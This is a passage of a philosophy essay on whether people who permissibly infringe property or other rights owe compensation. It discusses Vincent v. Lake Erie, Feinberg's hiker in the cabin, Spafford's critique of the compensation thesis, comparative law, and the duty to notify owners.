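But if the Reynolds had pounded the dock all night and then sunk beside it, the company would have gained nothing, yet it would be strange if losing the ship cancelled the debt for the dock. A defender of the enrichment theory might say that the company still gained a chance of saving the ship. Even so, a gain does not seem to be enough to create a debt. Christie imagines a driver who parks in a friend's driveway at the beach. A storm throws the car against the house, which keeps it from being swept into the sea. The driver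 has gained from the house just as the company gained from the dock, but Christie doubts that he owes his friend for the damage. The company's case differs because its crew chose to use the dock, and a defender of the enrichment theory needs to explain why that choice matters.

Keating's own answer is that it would be wrong for the company to save its ship by damaging the dock and then not pay for the damage. The crew did the right thing by staying, but it is only fair that whoever benefits from an act should bear its costs. This handles the case of the sunken ship fairly well, since a company that risks someone else's dock to save its ship should cover the loss even if the ship sinks. It also explains why the court could demand payment without wanting to discourage captains from staying at the dock.

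His principle needs some limit, because a new shop also benefits at the expense of the old one across the road, yet owes it nothing. Keating limits it by saying that existing legal entitlements had already placed most of the risk of the storm on the ship's owner. In other words, the company had to bear the cost because it owned the ship but not the dock. So his account also depends on property rights, though not on the right to exclude, and is closer to the repaired version of infringement theory than it first appears.

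Infringement theory and Keating's principle still differ over who should pay when someone damages property to rescue a stranger. Infringement theory can make the rescuer pay because he infringed the owner's claim. The 1965 Restatement also makes him pay. Under Keating's principle, it would be more natural to make the stranger pay, because the stranger received the benefit.

### Christie's case against building on *Vincent*

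Christie accepts that the company should have paid, but he objects to using the decision as authority for cases like the cabin, because nothing in the judgment suggests the crew's lives were in danger. They replaced the lines safely, and the worst outcome anyone mentioned was ending up on a muddy bank. The majority did remark that a starving man who takes food should pay for it when he can. But a court's remark about a question it did not have to decide has little authority, and Christie thinks this remark was wrong.

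The table shows how courts have ruled in several of the cases that he and the Alberta comment discuss.

| Case | What happened | What was in danger | Did the owner recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mouse's Case* (England, 1609) | A ferry passenger threw another's casket overboard in a storm | Lives | No |
| *Newcomb v. Tisdale* (California, 1881) | Defendants cut a levee | Lives and property, according to the defendants | Not if a jury found it necessary |
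| *Vincent* (Minnesota, 1910) | A crew kept a ship tied to a dock | A ship | Yes, $500 |
| *Esso v. Southport* (England, 1956) | A tanker in difficulty discharged oil that fouled the plaintiff's premises | Lives, a ship and its cargo | No |
| *Manor* (Canada, 1965) | A captain kept a ship tied to a wharf | A ship and its crew | No |
| *Ruiz v. Forman* (Texas, 1974) | A driver swerved onto private land to avoid an oncoming vehicle | The driver | Yes, for $270 of damage |

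When lives were at stake, the property's owner usually bore the loss. Maritime law is similar. If a crew throws cargo overboard to save a ship, the owners of the ship and the cargo share the loss, but the people whose lives were saved contribute nothing. The Texas decision is the main exception, and Christie notes that the only case that clearly follows the 1965 Restatement cites no other authority. According to the Restatement's notes, there is "scarcely any authority" for section 263. The notes refer the reader to *Mouse's Case*, in which the owner of the casket got nothing.

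Christie also argues that a duty to pay would have bad effects. A pilot making a forced landing might choose rocky ground over a smooth field because the field has valuable flower beds, and a passer-by might hesitate to rescue a stranger if he would have to pay for the damage. This is a good argument against charging rescuers, but a weaker one against charging the people they save. An airline or its insurer could also pay for the flower beds, so the pilot wouldn't have to think about them.

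In another respect, Christie is stricter than the Restatement, because he denies that anyone has a privilege to destroy a stranger's property merely to save his own. Suppose one neighbour could save his Van Gogh by stopping a leak with the other's 350-year-old family Bible, and the other could use the Van Gogh's canvas to keep the Bible dry. The Restatement might justify either of them, and Christie asks whether the privilege then belongs to whoever grabs the other's property first. On his reading, the crew of the Reynolds had no privilege and damaged the dock intentionally, or at least recklessly. This reading is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that the crew had shown good judgment and prudent seamanship.

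Christie also distinguishes destroying property from consuming it. He thinks that in 1910 a diabetic who took a stranger's insulin to save his own life would almost certainly have been guilty of theft. Feinberg's hiker ate the owner's food and burned his furniture, so her legal position is less secure than philosophers tend to assume. Christie allows that local custom might help her, and mentions reports that people in remote parts of Alaska used to leave cabins unlocked and stocked for travellers in need.

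Christie's survey seriously weakens the claim that courts make people pay for saving their lives. It weakens Feinberg's moral claim less, and he does not deny that moral obligations arise. He thinks they vary with the circumstances and might require more than full replacement value, or only gratitude and a willingness to be as generous when someone else is in trouble.

### Canada and Germany

In *Manor*, the Exchequer Court of Canada heard a case almost identical to *Vincent* and reached the opposite result. The captain of the *Sir John Crosbie* decided to stay in port during a storm, his crew put out extra ropes, and the ship damaged the wharf. In each case the wharf owner alleged negligence and the court found none. The Canadian court dismissed the claim on that basis, while the Minnesota majority went on to ask whether the company should pay anyway. *Manor* is weak evidence that Canadian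 judges considered and rejected the American rule, because the court never mentioned the defence of necessity.

The Alberta comment says some of the resistance to this rule comes from the belief that only people at fault should pay. John Salmond, who wrote a leading treatise on torts, held that a loss should stay where it falls unless shifting it serves some purpose. He thought the only such purpose was generally to punish wrongful intent or negligence. But he was writing about people who cause harm unintentionally. The crew of the Reynolds could see what the ship was doing to the dock, so his principle does not clearly cover them.

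English judges have generally allowed the owner nothing in these cases. But Patrick Devlin, the trial judge in *Southport*, was not prepared to hold, without further thought, that a man may damage another's property merely to save his own and pay nothing. He also doubted that a court could be asked to decide whether someone may do £5,000 of damage to save £10,000.

Under section 904 of the German Civil Code, an owner may not forbid interference with his property if it is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened damage is disproportionately great compared with the damage the interference causes him. He may, however, demand compensation. American law requires only that the interest saved be worth at least as much as the one sacrificed, so the German threshold is closer to Thomson's requirement that an infringement do sufficiently more good than respecting the claim. Christie finds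 the section hard to apply. He cites a commentator who dismissed the idea that someone caught in the rain could seize a stranger's raincoat to protect his own suede coat. He also thinks it is unclear whether an owner can demand compensation when the danger was to someone's life, as in the cabin case.

### Damage for the public good

The traditional American rule is less generous to owners when the danger is to the public. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for buildings destroyed to stop a fire from spreading. Christie lists similar decisions about wallpaper stripped from the homes of smallpox victims and cedar trees cut down to protect apple orchards. The rule of no compensation covers property that governments destroy, but they have to pay for property they take to use, even in an emergency.

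If a house in the path of a fire would have burned anyway, its owner loses little when the fire brigade pulls it down. But the cedars in Virginia would have survived. Their owners lost them to save other people's apple trees, which looks very much like damaging a dock to save a ship. If the shipping company should pay because it chose to put its loss on someone else, it is hard to see why a state that does the same should not, especially as it can spread the cost over all its taxpayers.

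German law has long accepted this reasoning under the name *Aufopferung*, or sacrifice. The Prussian General Code of 1794 required an individual's rights to yield to the common good when the two conflicted, and required the state to compensate anyone it compelled to sacrifice his special rights. German courts still recognise the principle. Its wording suits infringement theory, because a person can sacrifice only something that he has. On a specificationist view, the owner of the cedars never had a right that they remain standing in those circumstances.

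Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) describes two of the recent American lawsuits over damage by the police. In June 2022, police in South Bend, Indiana, fired 30 tear gas canisters into Amy Hadley's home, smashed windows and punched holes in the walls. They were looking for a fugitive who had never been there, because they wrongly believed he had used her internet connection. Hadley put the damage at $16,000 or more, and her insurance covered only part of it. About two months later, a fugitive barricaded himself in Carlos Pena's printing shop in Los Angeles. A SWAT team destroyed the shop and its equipment, the fugitive escaped, and the city refused to pay the roughly $60,000 that Pena said he had lost.

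Hadley and Pena both relied on the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and both lost. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which heard Hadley's case, requires no compensation for property destroyed under the "police power", a government's general authority to protect the public. The Ninth Circuit, which heard Pena's, has a narrower rule, under which the government owes nothing if the police action was necessary. Necessity played the opposite role in *Vincent*, where the Minnesota court held that it allowed the crew to stay at the dock but still made the company pay.

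The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) shows that the justices declined to hear either case on October 19, 2026. This left the judgments in place without endorsing them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that it was still an "open question" whether the lower courts' approaches fit the Supreme Court's precedents, and that few of the decisions explained where an exception for the police power comes from. She wanted more lower courts to consider it first. Meanwhile, owners depend largely on the goodwill of local officials. *Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026), a study by the Institute for Justice, which campaigns for property rights, found that governments often refuse to pay for such damage although they could easily afford to.

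The two cases are morally different. Pena's fugitive was in the shop, so the raid may have been justified by the actual facts. The raid on Hadley's home was justified at most by the evidence available at the time, and her complaint seems, if anything, stronger. The Seventh Circuit's categorical rule does not take that difference into account.

### From legal rules to moral rights

Legal practice helps the infringement theorist most against the objection that it is incoherent, or plainly unjust, to make someone pay for doing what he should have done. The Minnesota court found that the crew had acted prudently and that the company was still liable, and American lawyers have worked with that combination for more than a century. But the law does not establish why the company owed the money, since a surviving claim, a primary liability and Keating's principle of fairness would each account for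 the same $500.

*Vincent* is also not fully independent evidence about morality. The majority supported its ruling by appealing to what theologians say about a starving man who takes food. The judges therefore relied on a moral judgment much like the one most people make about the hiker, so a philosopher who cites their decision to confirm that judgment is partly counting the same evidence twice.

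Legislatures and courts also have reasons to grant or refuse payment that are unrelated to anyone's rights. A US statute partly compensates farmers whose cattle must be slaughtered because of foot-and-mouth disease, and Christie points out that farmers are more likely to cooperate if they expect some money. In 1964, the House of Lords held that the British government had to compensate the Burmah Oil Company for property destroyed in wartime to keep it from the enemy. The next year, Parliament passed the War Damage Act, which restored the older rule and ended the company's claim. The Act presumably didn't change what, if anything, the government morally owed the company.

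## Who should pay, how much, and after an innocent mistake

In *Vincent*, the steamship company had to pay because its ship had damaged someone else's dock. If the company had owned the dock too, it would have saved the ship at its own expense. The legal scholar Richard Epstein asked in 1973 why a shipowner should be able to pass that expense on to someone else merely because he does not own the dock. Thomson calls this a good question. It also applies to the cabin, since a hiker who broke into her own cabin would have to replace the window herself.

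Epstein's question casts doubt on leaving the owner to pay, but it does not explain why the hiker is liable. If lightning had broken the window, nobody would have owed the owner anything. The philosophers Loren Lomasky and John Gardner each tried to explain why a loss that another person imposes is different.

### Projects and persisting reasons

Lomasky, as Chapman summarises him, asks people to see themselves as "project pursuers" with lives of their own to lead. A project, in this sense, is a long-term end that gives structure to someone's life. On his view, each person has a very weighty duty not to infringe others' rights, but may do so to escape death or a moral catastrophe. Spafford reconstructs Lomasky's argument for compensation without relying on the rest of his theory. By sheltering in the cabin, the hiker saves her own projects and does nothing for the owner's. It would be unfair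 for him to bear the cost when she gets the benefit, so she should pay.

This explains the hiker's debt well, but Spafford points out that infringers are not always the ones who benefit. If someone damages A's property to help B, and only B gains, Lomasky's principle gives no reason to make the infringer pay. Keating's account of *Vincent* has the same consequence. Both principles apply to beneficiaries, so an infringer has to pay only if she is one.

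Gardner's argument, from *Torts and Other Wrongs* (2019), covers infringers who gain nothing:

1. Every duty rests on some more basic reason.
2. Once someone has breached a duty, it may be too late to do what the duty required, but the reason behind it remains.
3. Some other action may now serve that reason, though less well.
4. So the person who breached the duty has a reason, and often a duty, to do that instead.

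His example is a bus fare. Passengers have a duty to pay when they board, because paying helps keep the company willing to run buses. A passenger who forgets can no longer pay before the ride, but she now has the same reason to post a cheque.

In the cabin case, the owner's interest in a sound window is a reason not to break it. For three days, the hiker's need for shelter from the storm outweighs that reason. Once the hiker is safe, nothing outweighs it, and paying for new glass is the next best way to serve the owner's interest. A specificationist could also accept this version of the argument, because it requires only that the reason for the duty still apply after the storm.

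Spafford objects that paying money does not always serve the reason behind a duty. If someone reads another person's diary, a cheque does nothing for the owner's privacy. Spafford also objects that Gardner does not explain why the infringer in particular should pay. Every passenger has the same reason to keep the buses running, and money from any of them would serve it. So if one passenger fails to pay, the others seem to have as much reason as she does to make up the difference. Gardner could answer that the passenger who failed to pay has a special reason because the failure was hers, but Spafford thinks this assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

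The strength of the second objection depends largely on the example. The bus company needs money, and it does not matter whose, but some duties rest on reasons that only one person has. Thomson's widget manufacturer has to deliver to company D because he promised to, and no other manufacturer did. If that reason still applies after he fails to deliver, it is a reason for him alone to make up D's loss. Gardner's argument is weaker for the cabin, since everybody has the same reason to leave the owner's window intact. To single out the hiker, Gardner would have to say that each person's reason concerns her own conduct, so that she has a reason not to be the one who leaves the owner worse off. That claim would need separate support, though it would not beg the question, because it describes the hiker's reasons before she has broken anything.

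### Rescuing someone else

The debt is harder to assign when the infringer acts for a stranger. Wójtowicz, Dominiak and Wysocki (2024), in *A Duty to Rescue and Its Cost*, imagine a man drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by can easily save him, but only by trampling somebody else's flower bed. They assume that the passer-by has a duty to rescue him, and ask whether the passer-by, the drowning man or the owner of the flowers should bear the cost.

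They think the answer depends on how the owner's right compares with the duty to rescue. If the right is more stringent, the passer-by ought to let the man drown, and deserves punishment if he tramples the flowers to save him. They cite the libertarian Walter Block, who would punish a father for stealing bread to feed his starving child. If the duty to rescue cancels the right, the passer-by has infringed no right. They reject the first view because it conflicts with most people's moral judgments, and the second because it does not take property seriously enough. They conclude that the right survives but is less stringent than the duty, so the rescuer has to compensate the owner. The man he saved also has residual duties to the rescuer and the owner.

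Making the rescuer pay for the flowers seems hard on him, since he gained nothing and did only what he had to do. Thomson would let him share the cost with the owner but not pass on all of it, because nobody may "at will" charge others the full cost of his altruism. But a rescuer with a legal or moral duty to run through the flowers is not being altruistic at will, so it is less obvious that he should also have to replace them.

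Epstein's question suggests a way to divide the responsibility. If the rescuer had owned the flower bed, he might reasonably have asked the man he saved to help replace the flowers. By analogy, the owner could claim the money from the rescuer, who could then claim it from the rescued man. Spafford also mentions the possibility that, when someone infringes one claim as a side effect of enforcing another, everyone who had a duty to secure the second claim should share the cost. Adina Preda has defended this view for certain cases of this kind. If five people standing by the pond all had a duty to help, it would be odd if the only one who helped had to pay the whole bill.

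Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, varies the rescuer's relationship to the people he saves. A trolley is about to kill a dozen people, and pulling a switch would divert it onto a track where it would cut off J's arm. If the dozen save themselves by throwing a rock at the switch, they owe J compensation, provided that paying it would not cost them too much. If they have hired a bodyguard who pulls the switch, they and the bodyguard both owe it. Bazargan-Forward does not decide who should pay if a bystander pulls the switch without being asked.

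In *Permissible Rights Infringements, Benefits, and Compensation* (2021), Lisa Hecht defends the view that beneficiaries of a permissible infringement owe something to its victim. She rejects two existing arguments for this view, the Beneficiary Pays Principle and the Fairness Principle. She argues instead that beneficiaries have a special duty to alleviate the victim's harm, and that this duty is particularly stringent because of the tragic relationship between beneficiaries and victim.

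Merely benefiting seems too weak a ground for a debt. Christie doubted that the driver had to pay for the damage to the friend's house, which had saved the car from the sea. J's case differs from the friend's because somebody deliberately sacrificed her arm to save the dozen. That may be enough to connect the dozen to her, even if they never asked for it.

If Hecht is right, the compensation thesis is at best incomplete. Spafford defines it as the view that the infringer has a *unique* duty to compensate, one that nobody else shares. A person could reject this view and still think that somebody should compensate J, such as the people whose lives she saved with her arm.

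### Victims who are better off

J gains nothing when the trolley turns towards her, but some people harmed by a rescue are also saved by it. Suppose soldiers stop a massacre in which a villager would have been killed, but unavoidably destroy her house. In *Compensating beneficiaries*, Eggert (2024) argues that such victims can still have a claim to compensation, even though the soldiers acted permissibly and the victims may owe them their lives. She adds that the duty to compensate need not fall on the people who caused the harm.

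Whether the villager has lost anything depends on what we compare her situation with. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes three main accounts of suffering harm. On the *counterfactual* account, someone suffers harm if she is worse off than she would otherwise have been. On the *temporal* account, she suffers harm if she is worse off than she was before. On the *non-comparative* account, she suffers harm if she is badly off, whatever the alternatives.

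Suppose that, on some scale, the villager's life was worth 1,000 to her before the attack, death would have reduced this to 0, and losing her house leaves her at 700. She is 300 worse off than before but 700 better off than if the soldiers had stayed away, so on the counterfactual account she seems to have no complaint.

Eggert proposes a different baseline for some of these cases, which she calls *deontic*. It is what would have happened if everyone had acted as they ought to, rather than what would have happened without the harmful act. The attackers ought not to have attacked, and if they hadn't, the villager would still be at 1,000, so she has lost 300. Measured this way, the loss also seems to be the attackers' responsibility, because the soldiers did nothing that they ought not to have done. Bazargan-Forward agrees that the unjust aggressor should pay first. But he thinks that if the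 aggressor cannot or will not pay, the debt passes to the side that was in the right, provided that side both caused the harm and benefited from it.

Lawyers use a similar baseline. *Loss Counterfactuals* explains why courts leave other people's wrongs out of the comparison when they measure a loss. If one arsonist burns down a house that another would have burned down the next day, the first cannot escape liability by saying the owner is no worse off. Otherwise, one wrongdoer would benefit from another's wrong and the owner would have no remedy. This reasoning supports Eggert's way of measuring the villager's loss, but it gives no reason to make the soldiers pay, since they are not wrongdoers trying to escape liability.

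The deontic baseline would give strange results if applied everywhere. The passer-by at the pond ought to trample the flowers, so the owner loses his flower bed even if everyone does what they ought to do. Measured against that baseline, he has lost nothing. The same reasoning would cancel the debt of a parent who drives a sick child across the landowner's plantings, if the parent ought to do so. Eggert recommends the baseline only for certain cases, and it seems to work best when the emergency is somebody's fault. For a flood or a blizzard, the ordinary baseline of how the rights-holder would have fared without the infringement works better.

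Roberts (2006), in *The Counterfactual Conception of Compensation*, argues that philosophers have merely assumed that compensation should put people in the position they would otherwise have been in, and that this assumption can lead to absurd and even unjust results.

### Three claims about an innocent mistake

Spafford's case against the compensation thesis starts from two people who infringe a claim by mistake: the one who relied on an email that a computer glitch had sent, and the stranger who took a woman for her murderous twin. Spafford argues that these three claims about such cases cannot all be true:

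1. The person who made the mistake wronged the claimholder.
2. The compensation thesis is true.
3. It would be unfair for a blameless person to bear the full cost of such a mistake, and so unfair that no acceptable theory of rights can require it.

Someone who rejects the first claim has to explain what happened to the victim's right. Spafford considers several accounts of consent. Some say a person consents by forming an attitude, such as intending that someone do a certain thing. Others require her to communicate something, or to do both. The supposed sender of the email did neither and may have been asleep at the time. Forfeiture doesn't explain it either, since the woman with the broken-down car had only walked up to a stranger for help.

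A specificationist might say instead that the victim's right had an exception for misleading emails or for people who look like killers. Spafford replies that specificationists add exceptions to explain why an act is permissible, and these acts are not. That reply assumes that permissibility depends on the facts. A perspectivist would say that the person who relied on the email acted permissibly because her evidence was good. But a perspectivist may still want to keep the first claim, because it is hard to believe that the sender could lose her right because her computer glitched while she slept.

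Renée Jørgensen rejects the third claim in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (2019). She admits that it seems unfair to charge someone who was careful and had good evidence, but argues that somebody has to bear the cost and that leaving it with the victim would be even more unfair. The person who relied on the email at least chose to act, while the victim had no part in what happened. Jørgensen adds that some people are more likely than others to be the victims of such mistakes. If a social practice regularly produces misleading evidence about what a woman wants, several people may infringe her rights without being to blame. Making infringers pay would charge each of them for his own mistake instead of leaving her with the whole cost.

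Spafford answers that people can instead share the cost. Suppose two people each make a blameless mistake that costs the same woman 300. If victims bear the cost, she loses 600 and the others lose nothing. If infringers bear it, each of them loses 300 and she loses nothing. Spafford would divide each loss equally among all three, so that everyone loses 200. He thinks this is the fairest option because nobody is to blame. It also resolves Jørgensen's worry, since the woman no longer bears a special burden for being someone others tend to misread. He therefore keeps the third claim and rejects the compensation thesis.

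His solution makes each infringer pay for the other's mistake as well as his own. That would be reasonable if the three had agreed to insure one another, but otherwise the second infringer might object that the first one's mistake has nothing to do with him.

The argument also has a gap. Spafford's three claims conflict only if the infringer has to compensate for all of the loss, but he defines the compensation thesis as requiring her to compensate for *at least part* of it. Someone who thinks that the person who relied on the email should pay half of the sender's loss can accept all three claims. Spafford also recommends that split in a world with only two people.

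The main disagreement between Spafford's principle and the partial version of the compensation thesis appears when more than two people are involved. Suppose the email costs its supposed sender 400, and the supposed sender, the person who relied on the email and eight bystanders are all equally well off. Spafford's principle implies that each should bear 40. Under the partial version, the person who relied on the email might have to pay 200, and the bystanders would pay nothing. Spafford assumes throughout that only the people named in his examples exist, which keeps the examples simple but leaves out bystanders. Many people who would gladly split the cost between infringer and victim would not expect to owe a share as bystanders.

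Self-defence raises another difficulty. If the stranger in the twin case had been about to shoot, the woman would presumably have been allowed to kill him to save her own life, although he was blameless. Many writers on self-defence explain this by saying that, when only one of two people can escape harm, it is fairer for the harm to fall on the one responsible for the threat. Spafford sees two possible responses: to say that the two should toss a coin, which would mean giving up that explanation, or to say that his principle covers only costs that people can divide. The second is more attractive. Responsibility might then be a tie-breaker that decides who suffers a harm that cannot be shared, but not who pays a cost that can. This response would still need to be supported by an argument for why responsibility matters so much in one case and not at all in the other.

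### How far the argument reaches

The people in Spafford's two examples were justified only on the evidence. The hiker was justified on the facts as well, and she knew she was acting against someone's claim. It does not seem unfair to make her pay for the window, since she chose to break it, could see roughly what it would cost, and saved her life by doing so. The third claim is therefore much less plausible in her case, and without that claim there is no conflict.

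A defender of the compensation thesis could restrict it to people who knowingly act against a claim. Spafford notes that Thomson and Frederick already exempt some blameless infringers, but complains that they give no principled reason for doing so. The infringer's lack of knowledge would be such a reason. The hiker decides that the owner will bear a loss because of her emergency, and Epstein can fairly ask why the owner should bear it. The person who relied on the email made no such decision, because she thought she was doing what the sender wanted.

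Whether an infringer is to blame does not by itself settle whether he should pay. The widget manufacturer is blameless throughout, yet Thomson thinks he should absorb part of D's loss. She says only that an infringer's lack of fault sometimes suggests that the victim should bear the cost, and sometimes does not.

In *Responsibility and Compensation Rights*, Peter Vallentyne takes a middle position, suggesting that how much an infringer owes should depend on what she was responsible for. If she was responsible for violating a right, for instance because she did it knowingly, she owes compensation for all the resulting harm. If her act was not wrong, or she could not reasonably have known that it was, she owes compensation only for the harm she was responsible for causing, which may exclude harm she could not have foreseen.

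Suppose a burglar and the hiker each break the cabin's window, and in each case the draught knocks over a valuable vase that nobody could have seen from outside. It seems right that the burglar has to pay for both the window and the vase, while the hiker owes only for the window. This explains how an infringer can owe the owner something without owing for every accident that follows.

His proposal is less clear about innocent mistakes. The man who struck the twin knew that he would injure her, so he would probably have to pay for the injury, even though he had made a reasonable mistake about who she was. Suppose instead that the email asked its recipient to cut down an old tree in the sender's garden. She foresaw that the sender would lose the tree, but had no reason to think the sender would mind. Whether she has to pay depends on whether foreseeing the loss of the tree counts as foreseeing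 harm. Spafford would treat her and the stranger alike, and would not charge either of them the full cost.

### Coyotes and equal shares

Spafford's other argument against the compensation thesis relies on *luck egalitarianism*, the view that an inequality is just only if some choice by the worse-off person justifies it. He uses three stories to explain which choices justify an inequality. In each, a coyote bites someone and leaves her with incurable pain, while her neighbour's life is otherwise exactly as good as hers.

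In the first story, the victim was a baby whose parents had left her alone for a moment. A luck egalitarian would say her neighbour must make up part of her loss, enough to leave them equally well off. In the second, the victim wrestled a coyote for fun, and the neighbour owes her nothing. In the third, she went running in an area known to be safe, and a coyote that had just escaped from a zoo leaped out of a bush. Like the baby, she seems entitled to help, although she chose to go running and would not have been hurt if she had stayed at home.

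Spafford concludes from the third story that a person should bear the burden of a choice alone only if she is to blame for that burden, and that she cannot be to blame if she had no way to foresee it. Under the compensation thesis, the person who relied on the email bears a special burden without being to blame, so anyone who accepts the thesis has to reject his version of luck egalitarianism.

Spafford admits that this will not trouble people who already reject luck egalitarianism, such as libertarians. Even an egalitarian might resist, because the runner infringed nobody's claim and wants help with her own loss, while the person who relied on the email wants her victim to absorb part of a loss that she caused. Spafford considers an amendment on which people also bear costs alone if they have infringed a right, but he calls it arbitrary unless someone can explain why being blameless protects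 the runner and not the person who relied on the email. A rights theorist would explain this by saying that part of having a claim against someone is not having to share the costs she imposes, but that will not convince someone who thinks claims should give way to fairness here.

This argument, unlike his argument about innocent mistakes, applies to the cabin case, because it concerns how people's shares compare and not just whether someone made an error. It can also require an infringer to pay more than full compensation. Suppose the only two people in the world start out equally well off. One blamelessly infringes the other's claim, gaining 1,000 and causing a loss of 400. Together they have gained 600, so Spafford would give each a net gain of 300, which requires the infringer to pay 700.

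If the gain is *y* and the loss is *x*, each person ends up with (*y* − *x*)/2, and the infringer pays (*y* + *x*)/2. This is more than *x* whenever the gain is larger than the loss, so Spafford's principle can give the rights-holder more than the duty to compensate would, even though he rejects that duty. He also considers requiring the infringer to divide the gain equally and then pay full compensation. She would pay 1,100 in total and end up 100 worse off than if she had done nothing, while the rights-holder would be 700 better off. He reasonably concludes that fairness does not require the second payment.

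The hiker's case is different because her "gain" of 1,000 is her survival. If she and the owner were equally well off before the storm, the break-in only returns her to where she was and leaves him 400 worse off. There is no profit to share, only a loss of 400, so she pays him 200. The same figures apply to someone who infringes a claim by mistake and gains nothing.

| Rule | The infringer makes a new gain of 1,000 | The infringer only escapes a loss, or gains nothing |
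|---|---|---|
| No payment | Infringer +1,000, rights-holder −400 | Infringer 0, rights-holder −400 |
| Full compensation | Pays 400: infringer +600, rights-holder 0 | Pays 400: infringer −400, rights-holder 0 |
| Equal division | Pays 700: infringer +300, rights-holder +300 | Pays 200: infringer −200, rights-holder −200 |

Spafford's principle requires the hiker in the cabin case to pay for half of the window, though most people would probably expect her to pay for all of it. The principle is more attractive when someone profits from an infringement. For example, many participants in Levine and colleagues' study wanted Hank to give his neighbour half of the money he received for damaging the neighbour's property.

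The result also changes if the two people started out unequal. If the owner is much richer than the hiker, and no choice of hers justifies the difference, she may owe him nothing, and he may owe her something whether or not she breaks his window. Thomson agrees that it matters whether the victim can absorb a loss more easily than the infringer, but she treats this as one consideration among several. On Spafford's version of luck egalitarianism, the infringement makes no difference to how two blameless people should divide the cost, though he thinks the infringer may still owe an apology for it.

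Spafford also uses equal division against Lomasky. If the infringer has to share her gain, he says, the infringement no longer advances her projects in particular, and Lomasky loses his reason for charging her. This holds only if she does share it, and in most actual societies nobody equalises people's shares after an emergency, so the hiker keeps the whole benefit of the shelter. Spafford replies that she would then still owe a transfer, but as a matter of equality and not because she infringed a right. For the owner with the broken window, the difference would mainly be in the amount.

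### Losses that money cannot repair

All these calculations assume that a payment can offset the loss. Thomson notes that some losses, such as the loss of a life, cannot be compensated, and that nobody is at fault for failing to do the impossible. She thinks this is why philosophers choose such cases to show that a blameless person can rationally feel guilty. Bernard Williams used Agamemnon, who had to decide whether to sacrifice his daughter, and Ruth Marcus used Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Thomson suggests that their guilt would seem much less fitting if money could put things right afterwards.

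If a duty to compensate lapses when compensation is impossible, an infringer who breaks someone's arm owes her money, while one who kills her owes her nothing. It would be absurd to conclude that the killing leaves less to make up for. Feinberg avoids this conclusion in his tank example, where he says the survivor has an obligation to the dead child's parents. Gardner's argument can explain why such an obligation might exist even when full repair is impossible. No payment can serve the main reason for not killing someone, but if she supported a family, looking after them serves part of that reason.

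Money can also make up for part of an injury, and Bazargan-Forward thinks that this affects what people may do. Suppose that breaking one innocent person's arm, as a side effect, is the only way to save two others from broken arms. He presumes that this is normally impermissible because the gain is too small. But if the people responsible can and will give the victim $200,000, the payment relieves some of her suffering and might make the act permissible. He denies that any payment could cancel the harm completely, because the choice was hers to make even if she would have been just as happy with a broken arm and the money as with neither.

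One uncomfortable consequence is that rich people might be permitted to break an arm when poor people would not be. Wealth would matter only in close cases, unlike the cabin case, where the hiker's life is worth so much more than the window that she may break in whether or not she can pay. Bazargan-Forward could reply only that the victim is better off when the infringer can pay.

Bazargan-Forward also distinguishes between people who cannot pay and people who will not. Suppose again that a bystander can save a dozen people by diverting a trolley towards an innocent person, who will lose an arm. This time the dozen stand to lose only their own arms, and the bystander has no money. In one version, the dozen are destitute too. In another, they could easily compensate the victim together but do not intend to. The victim loses an arm and gets no compensation in either version, yet he argues that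 the culpable refusal makes the infringement worse and therefore harder to justify. The refusal does seem to be a reason against helping the second dozen, who could remove the difficulty by agreeing to pay. But they may be unable to talk to the bystander before the trolley arrives. If he then did not divert it, he would be leaving them to lose their arms because of something he expects them to do later.

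On this view, a hiker's break-in is also harder to justify if she plans never to pay for the window, though her life would still easily outweigh the damage. When an infringement kills someone, an intention to pay cannot make it easier to justify in this way, because a later payment may help the victim's family but cannot reduce the victim's own loss. The good that the killing does therefore has to outweigh the whole of that loss.

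## Notice, explanation and apology

Suppose the hiker leaves enough cash on the cabin table to cover the food, the furniture and a new window, but goes home without writing a note. She may have paid all the money she owes. But the owner will find a broken window, ash and banknotes, and he won't know who came in or why. Most people would probably think she still owes him at least a few lines of explanation.

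### Telling the owner

Thomson mentions telling the owner afterwards only in a parenthesis. In her example, a parent drives a sick child across A's meadow and does no harm. She asks whether the parent wouldn't do well to tell A later, since "the land is A's, after all".

"Would do well" sounds weaker than a duty. She says more firmly that fairness requires the widget manufacturer to warn both companies, but his warning comes before the loss and helps them reduce it. A harmless crossing leaves no loss to reduce, and the landowner may never find out that anyone was there.

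Whether the parent has to tell him matters for her theory because her two usual signs of a claim, release and compensation, are both missing when the crossing does no harm. A duty to tell him would be another sign of the claim, even in the empty meadow.

One test is to compare the parent with a walker on a public footpath that crosses the same meadow. Neither does any damage. If the landowner asks the walker whether she came through on Tuesday, she can reply, a little rudely, that it is none of his business. Asked the same question, the parent has to admit that he drove across, and he should be ready to say why. An infringement theorist can explain the difference by saying that the landowner had a claim against the parent's crossing but not against the walker's.

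A specificationist can fairly reply that the landowner's right has exceptions for footpaths and for dying children. The footpath is on the map, but only the parent knows about the child, so only he can show that his exception applied. On this view, he has to answer because the landowner needs to know whether anyone infringed his right, not because anyone did. The comparison therefore supports a duty to answer but doesn't settle which theory explains it.

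It is less clear that the parent has to volunteer the information. If the landowner lives next door, telling him is easy, and silence would begin to look like concealment. If he lives abroad and tracing him would take a day, nobody would blame the parent for not doing it. Thomson says that many considerations bear on whether someone has to provide compensation, and the same seems true of disclosure. When a crossing does no harm, the parent has at most a weak duty to report it, which a little inconvenience can outweigh.

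### What the owner can do with the news

The hiker has stronger reasons to tell the owner. The most urgent is that snow is blowing in through the window, and the sooner he knows, the less he will lose. A passer-by who noticed the window would also have some reason to tell him, but the hiker's is stronger because she broke it. The storm made it permissible to break the window, but not to leave the cabin open for the rest of the winter, so it doesn't excuse her if the floor rots because she never got in touch.

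The owner also needs to know whom to ask for payment. The hiker left cash on the table, but she chose the amount herself and may not have realised that one of the chairs was an heirloom. Under what Calabresi and Melamed called a liability rule, someone other than the taker sets the price, and the owner can't dispute the hiker's figure without knowing who she is.

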